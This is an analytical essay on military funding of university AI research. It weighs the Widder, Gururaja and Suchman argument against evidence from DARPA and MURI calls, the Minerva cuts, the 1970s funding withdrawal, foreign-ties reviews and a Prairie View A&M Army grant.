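DARPA announced in *Class is in Session* (2023) that university and industry teams would do the work. Two of the five lead organisations were universities (the University of California San Diego and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), according to ExecutiveGov's *GE Research, Boston Fusion Among 5 Organizations Selected*.

Suchman doubts that systems like these can deliver what the military hopes for. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, she argues that AI won't lift the "fog of war", the confusion that keeps commanders from knowing what is going on. She points out that militaries don't publish the details outsiders need to check their targeting systems. In place of those details, she cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1% of the predictions matched reported crimes.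 Her complaint about secrecy is a good one, but the policing figure is a weak guide to military AI because forecasting crimes is a very different task from recognising what is happening in a video.

### Teaming and lethality

Much of DARPA's later language is about "human-machine teaming", meaning AI that works with soldiers as a partner. In a 2020 call for postdoctoral fellows, DARPA sought software that could judge the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera. Because the camera can't see the wearer's face, the software would have to use speech, movement and other people's reactions. In 2022, officials promoted more autonomous systems as a way to speed up missions, reduce the mental load on soldiers and keep them further from danger. Widder and colleagues argue that talk of teamwork reassures people that humans remain in control and makes further automation of weapons easier to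 justify.

The most bluntly worded call came in February 2019, when DARPA's Strategic Technology Office asked for technologies to give the US military "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". Its concept, Mosaic Warfare, would divide the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage, among many crewed and uncrewed machines that commanders could recombine as needed. The office defined lethality as the ability "to deliver a desired effect at will", regardless of which systems were used.

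Widder, Gururaja and Suchman dispute that American dominance is eroding, pointing out that the United States spent more on defence in 2023 than the next ten countries combined. But one year's spending can't show whether a lead is growing or shrinking.

The DARPA calls clearly show that the agency wants AI for battlefield use, but they don't by themselves show that basic research contributes to it. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman chose these documents because they mentioned battlefield use, so it is unsurprising that they mention it often. To connect the calls with the MURI or Bush grants, someone would have to follow a particular result, student or professor from one of those grants into a weapons programme. Such cases may well exist, but the paper doesn't trace one.

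### MURI and Minerva after 2023

MURI is still running, on a somewhat smaller scale. On 29 October 2026 the Pentagon announced $150 million for 20 teams at 57 institutions, an average of $7.5 million per team over five years, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). That is about a fifth less, before adjusting for inflation, than the $185 million for 26 teams at 52 institutions reported in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards*.

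Researchers sent in 451 outlines for the latest round, and reviewers narrowed the field to 74 full proposals. With about 23 outlines for every award, officials can select the work they want without pressing anyone to change direction, much as Glantz and Albers found at Stanford. Officials also stay involved after the award. In the fiscal 2026 call, the Office of Naval Research credits the programme's success to "close management" by military programme officers and their "active role in providing research guidance". This is better evidence that the military steers basic research than most of the wording Widder and colleagues quote, because it describes what officials do once the work is under way.

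Minerva has closed. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reported that the Pentagon moved to end it in early 2020, when critics said it had never quite met expectations. Minerva survived, but in 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was "scrapping its social science research portfolio". The cancelled projects listed by Free Government Information, a website about government documents, include studies of climate hazards in the African Sahel and migration from Central America. Evans (2025), a researcher who lost three Pentagon-funded projects, including an Army-funded study of AI policy, wrote that Minerva was "shuttered in its entirety".

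The cuts stopped more than 90 studies, according to sottvi.news' *Pentagon abruptly ends all funding for social science research*. The Pentagon said future research "must address pressing needs to develop and field advanced military capabilities". Widder, Gururaja and Suchman had written that calls for proposals "effectively" steered university research towards military ends. If Minerva's calls had done so, officials would have had little reason to close it for doing too little for the military. But politics clearly played a part too, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the decision by saying the department doesn't do "climate change crap".

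## The dispute over taking military money

Widder presented the argument at a University of Michigan workshop on political economy and algorithms on 11 April 2025, using the paper's abstract with "we" changed to "I", and gave an interview to the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2026. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal, and nobody seems to have published a criticism that names it. Most people who argue about military money for universities are taking part in an older and wider dispute, not replying to this paper.

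### The implicated subject

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two AI researchers in Montreal, use the argument to explain how their own field contributes to weapons. They presented the paper at the AI for Peace workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept the whole 2024 argument and overstate parts of it. They drop the cautious "may" of the original introduction and write that the category of basic research "serves the purpose of creating a moral shelter". They also describe long-term relationships with researchers as a criterion for winning a grant. In the 2024 Bush call, such relationships were an aim of the programme rather than a criterion, although reviewers did give credit for training students.

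Widder, Gururaja and Suchman add the idea of the "implicated subject", a term from Michael Rothberg's work on historical injustice. An implicated subject contributes to an unjust system or benefits from it, without controlling it or directly harming anyone. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because their methods end up in weapons and because the race for military AI brings them grants, high salaries and status. They want researchers to recognise their position and use it to change the system, and they don't mean the term as an accusation of guilt.

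The idea covers a case that the 2024 argument handles badly, that of a mathematician who wins a Bush fellowship and continues exactly the same research. Under Rothberg's definition, benefiting is enough to implicate someone, whether or not the Pentagon steered the work. But the definition also implicates people who have never taken a military grant, such as a student on a civilian scholarship whose image recognition method is used in a drone, and perhaps everyone whose taxes bought the drone. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia agree that most people are implicated in something, but if so, a researcher can't use the concept to decide whether to turn down a particular grant.

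Widder, Gururaja and Suchman recommend refusing military funding "when possible". They argue that refusal frees research from the direct influence of military incentives, and that accepting the money, even for basic research, makes close ties between universities and the military seem normal and helps knowledge and people move between them. As alternatives, they suggest civilian government grants, foundations, professional societies, crowdfunding and "industry partnerships with an ethical mission". The last suggestion is in tension with their own account of how deeply the big technology companies are involved in military work.

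Widder, Gururaja and Suchman suggest that researchers who can't avoid military money examine how their work serves military agendas and find ways to "sabotage them through collective direct action". They don't discuss the fact that a professor who signed a grant agreement with that in mind would be deceiving the funder. They are more careful about who is in a position to resist, pointing out that tenured professors have more freedom than early-career researchers and that international students may risk more than local ones by protesting.

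Widder and colleagues don't go this far. They never tell academics to give the money back.

### Refusal as testimony

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at Michigan, takes no military money. He told Trinity News that his refusal is "a testimony", which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". He acknowledges that military agencies fund some "virtuous research", but accepting even a harmless grant would make his testimony less clear.

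Widder and colleagues cite Kuipers when they describe the distinction between basic and applied research as the main one researchers draw. His testimony doesn't depend on that distinction, because he objects to the funder rather than to what a particular project might lead to. He could disagree with them about how funding calls steer research and still refuse military money. He needs to agree only with their conclusion that calling the work "basic" doesn't settle whether to take the money.

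The argument for refusal as testimony also holds up against the usual objection that somebody else will take the grant. Somebody surely will, given how many researchers compete for each award, so one professor's refusal has almost no effect on the Pentagon. But as a public statement it may still change other people's minds, especially if the Pentagon would have liked to fund that professor.

Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026) want scientists to refuse military funding collectively. Their manifesto rejects military funding of research and any use of the signatories' own work for war or surveillance. The signatories work mostly in Europe and include the physicist Carlo Rovelli. They argue that nobody can guarantee what a future government will do with a technology, so one that a democracy develops to defend itself may later serve an authoritarian regime. This argument doesn't depend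 on the wording of any funding call, and it should worry even people who trust the present government.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman also argue that a university that relies heavily on defence money, as they say American ones do, would have to restructure its finances to give it up, and that this would take sustained political action.

Other parts of the manifesto are weaker. They write that "Weapons have never been built not to be used", but the thousands of nuclear missiles that governments have built for deterrence are a large exception. They mention that Ukraine spends more than 30% of its GDP on defence, but don't explain what a country under invasion should do instead.

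The quantum scientists agree with Widder and colleagues that basic research can serve the military, but they say little about whether funding calls change what professors propose. They acknowledge that many researchers have very few funding options and invite scientists with military grants to join the debate. They also call for a public database of all military-funded projects at public universities. A good database would let people check which proposals the Pentagon picked.

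Not all opponents of AI weapons reject military partners. *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), a report by the peace group PAX, says that working with the military is "not necessarily problematic in itself" and gives autonomous landing, refuelling and navigation as less controversial uses. PAX wants universities to judge work by how people could use it. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because missiles need navigation, one of PAX's own examples, at least as much as cargo planes do.

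### The case for taking the money

The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, agrees with much of what Widder and colleagues say about the results of basic research, but is proud of those results. In *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, Pyati writes for the association that slow or badly informed decisions in battle lead to deaths, and that AI helps soldiers recognise targets faster, manage supplies and make sense of more data than people can read. The techniques behind this AI came from universities.

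Pyati's main example is the neural network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of training these networks that later became essential to deep learning. Hinton and his collaborators, she says, depended on sustained support from the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF. She stresses that such ideas came from curiosity, "without any clear military application in mind", and became central to defence only decades later. The same techniques also have many civilian uses, so a grant that helps the military may also help hospitals.

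The Science Coalition (2025), another group that speaks for research universities, adds that China is investing heavily in research with military applications. It also puts the economic return on federal money for university defence research at "up to $10 for every $1 spent". That figure is only a maximum, so the actual return could be much lower, and the useful comparison would be with the return on civilian research.

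Pyati accepts that basic research ends up serving the military but disputes that military aims directed it. Her history still helps Widder and colleagues, because it shows that even basic research done purely out of curiosity can lead to faster targeting. Her point that early AI researchers couldn't have predicted the applications doesn't transfer well to the present, because a professor who answers a funding call that mentions artillery targeting already knows of one.

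But the same history is also a problem for people who refuse military money. Civilian agencies helped pay for the work on neural networks, and the researchers published their results, so armies could have used them whoever had paid. Refusing Pentagon money keeps a professor and their students out of the military's network of contacts, and it can serve as testimony, but it doesn't stop the military from using published ideas in weapons. Anyone who worries mainly about what happens to the ideas has more reason to care about how governments use them than about who funds the research.

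### Regulating the weapons

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) say AI researchers should help write the rules for military AI. They think that civilian advances in AI move into weapons very easily and that militaries lack the expertise to regulate the result. Four of the five work at Harvard, and Lushenko works at the US Army War College.

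They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. First, it must need machine learning to function, and this must create risks specific to AI, such as mistaking targets in unfamiliar terrain. Second, the AI must contribute with some autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. These conditions would cover software that advises a commander as well as a drone that picks its own targets, and they avoid the long argument about what counts as "fully autonomous".

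They want to ban the most dangerous uses outright, so that AI never makes nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and never gives orders to human soldiers. For other uses, they want governments to agree on how to test performance, through a standing forum that can update the standards as the technology changes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give universities advice closer to that of the people who refuse military money. They say universities should disclose military funding, keep military and civilian staff and equipment apart, and ensure that students join classified work only by choice. They also suggest review boards like those for biosafety. One reason is physical safety. Under the Geneva Conventions' Protocol I, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, and they fear that this could apply to universities and even to individual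 researchers. The danger is greater for buildings, since the protocol protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

They share the 2024 argument's concern that defence money redirects AI researchers towards military work. They pay little attention to the word "basic", because they judge a weapon by how it behaves and not by how the research behind it began. They disagree with Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia about contact with the military, writing that researchers who want to shape policy "must engage with military actors".

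The Pentagon also hopes for that kind of contact, and may encourage Bush fellows to sit on its advisory boards. Widder and colleagues would presumably say that it had enlisted any fellow who did. They may be right, but being enlisted is worth it if the fellow helps keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The real risk is that advisers stop giving unwelcome advice. That should be less likely if they don't need a grant from the people they advise.

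### What happened after the 1970s cuts

American universities have already lost much of their military funding once. The DoD was the largest funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering until 1970. Political pressure cut its university funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and that funding never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) traced the effects in *Retreating from Science*, partly by comparing early-career scientists who had DoD funding in 1970 with their peers.

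The DoD-funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, and many went to industry. Across the research system, the cuts reduced the number of university scientists, the number of PhDs and research output. Some of the scientists became more likely to patent, but science-based innovation in related technologies seems to have declined overall. The United States also lost some of its lead in the fields that the DoD had driven.

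The postwar funding boom in American physics ended at the close of the 1960s, according to Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026). Comparing scientists with their peers helps separate the effects of losing military money from those of the general slump, provided the peers worked in similar fields.

Gross and colleagues also offer better evidence that university research serves the military than Widder and colleagues do. Funding calls can show only what the Pentagon hopes to get from universities, but Gross and colleagues have evidence of what it lost after the cuts. Fewer PhDs entered the defence industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first, then declined for a long time.

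Whether that was bad depends on what one thinks of the American military. Someone who believes the military deters wars will see damage to both science and security. A pacifist could think the policy worked, despite the large loss to science. Economists can measure that loss by counting patents and PhDs, but they can't determine from those counts whether it was justified.

The study also describes one kind of withdrawal, in which politicians removed the money from the whole system at once. If Congress moved the Pentagon's university budget to the NSF, science might suffer far less. If a single professor refuses a grant, the money goes to the next applicant and the professor loses the funding.

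Leaving the university doesn't necessarily mean leaving military work either. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), one researcher says that the military funding of the non-profit where they worked contributed to their decision to move to industry. That may have looked like a way out ten years ago, but Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that Google, Microsoft and Meta have since made agreements with arms manufacturers.

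Some critics of military research saw an advantage in the restrictions of the 1970s. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* says that after the Mansfield Amendment, military work either left the universities or became more obvious within them, which made it easier to judge. If the problem is that the word "basic" hides a military purpose, requiring the Pentagon to state the purpose is a less drastic remedy than losing the money.

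Refusing military money is also harder when civilian money is scarce. In early 2025 the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in NIH and NSF grants, affecting about 3,800 projects, according to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026). The proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have cut the NSF by 55%.

*The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) estimates that if universities lost 40% of their external research funding, more than half of the faculty at almost half of the top tier of research universities would have minimal research funding. The estimate covers external funding from all sources, but the Pentagon supplies 44% of federal funding for university computer science, so a computer science department that gave up Pentagon money without replacing it could easily face a loss on that scale.

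### Thirty universities and their foreign ties

A funder can have power over how a university behaves but not over what its professors study. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their links with organisations on its Section 1286 list of Chinese, Russian and Iranian bodies it considers a security risk. The universities ranged from Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins to Drake University and Portland State, but did not include Carnegie Mellon.

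All 30 universities did what the Pentagon wanted. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* that the reviews led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October without naming any university that would lose money. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that institutions that fell short of its security standards were "on notice".

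The Pentagon has a legal basis for some of this. It is barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with anyone on the list, and the rule applies even to professors whose work is highly abstract. But universities also cut ties, as a precaution, with organisations that weren't on the list, which is good evidence of leverage. The money may not have been the only reason. No university wants to explain to Congress why it kept a partnership that the Pentagon had called dangerous, and some of the ties may have mattered little.

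Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, writes that institutions are threatened with losing "federal funding", which would include far more than defence grants. The ban, as published on the Pentagon's website, covers only the department's own money. Even so, few university presidents would want to test whether the threat extends to other federal money.

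The reviews show that universities will change their conduct to protect the money. They don't show that anyone at Berkeley or Duke changed research topic, though a professor who loses a foreign partner may have to drop their shared project. The reviews support Widder and colleagues' claim that "financial dependencies" hold universities and the military together, but offer little support for their separate claim that calls for proposals redirect research.

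### The AI centre at Prairie View

A grant to Prairie View A&M, a historically Black university in Texas, is a better test of whether military money influences research topics. The university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026) announces a five-year, $9.9 million grant from the US Army Materiel Command, one of the largest federal research grants in the university's 150-year history. The grant will pay for an AI centre called COMMAND-AI, which will work on manufacturing and 3D printing, military communications, and cybersecurity.

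The centre will also support two new doctoral programmes, in computer science and mechanical engineering, and help the university in its attempt to join the top tier of research universities. This influences the university more deeply than paying for a project would. A professor at a large university who loses a Pentagon grant still has a department, but at Prairie View defence money will partly determine which doctoral subjects are offered, who can study them and what equipment they have. Some of these effects will outlast the grant.

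The Army may not have had to change anyone's mind. Prairie View says the centre builds on its existing strengths in AI, and its researchers may have wanted to work on secure communications for years. The university also put national defence in the headline and describes the work as applied and "defense-relevant", so nobody hid the purpose behind the word "basic".

Refusing the money would have had different consequences at Prairie View than at MIT. Prairie View's students would have lost doctoral places and research experience, while the Army could have offered the money to another university. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's qualifier "when possible" allows for such cases. Prairie View would probably find the advice of Simmons-Edler and colleagues more useful. They recommend disclosing the funding and making sure that a student can take the new computer science PhD without working on defence.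 Giving students that option will be difficult if most of the programme's research money comes from the Army.
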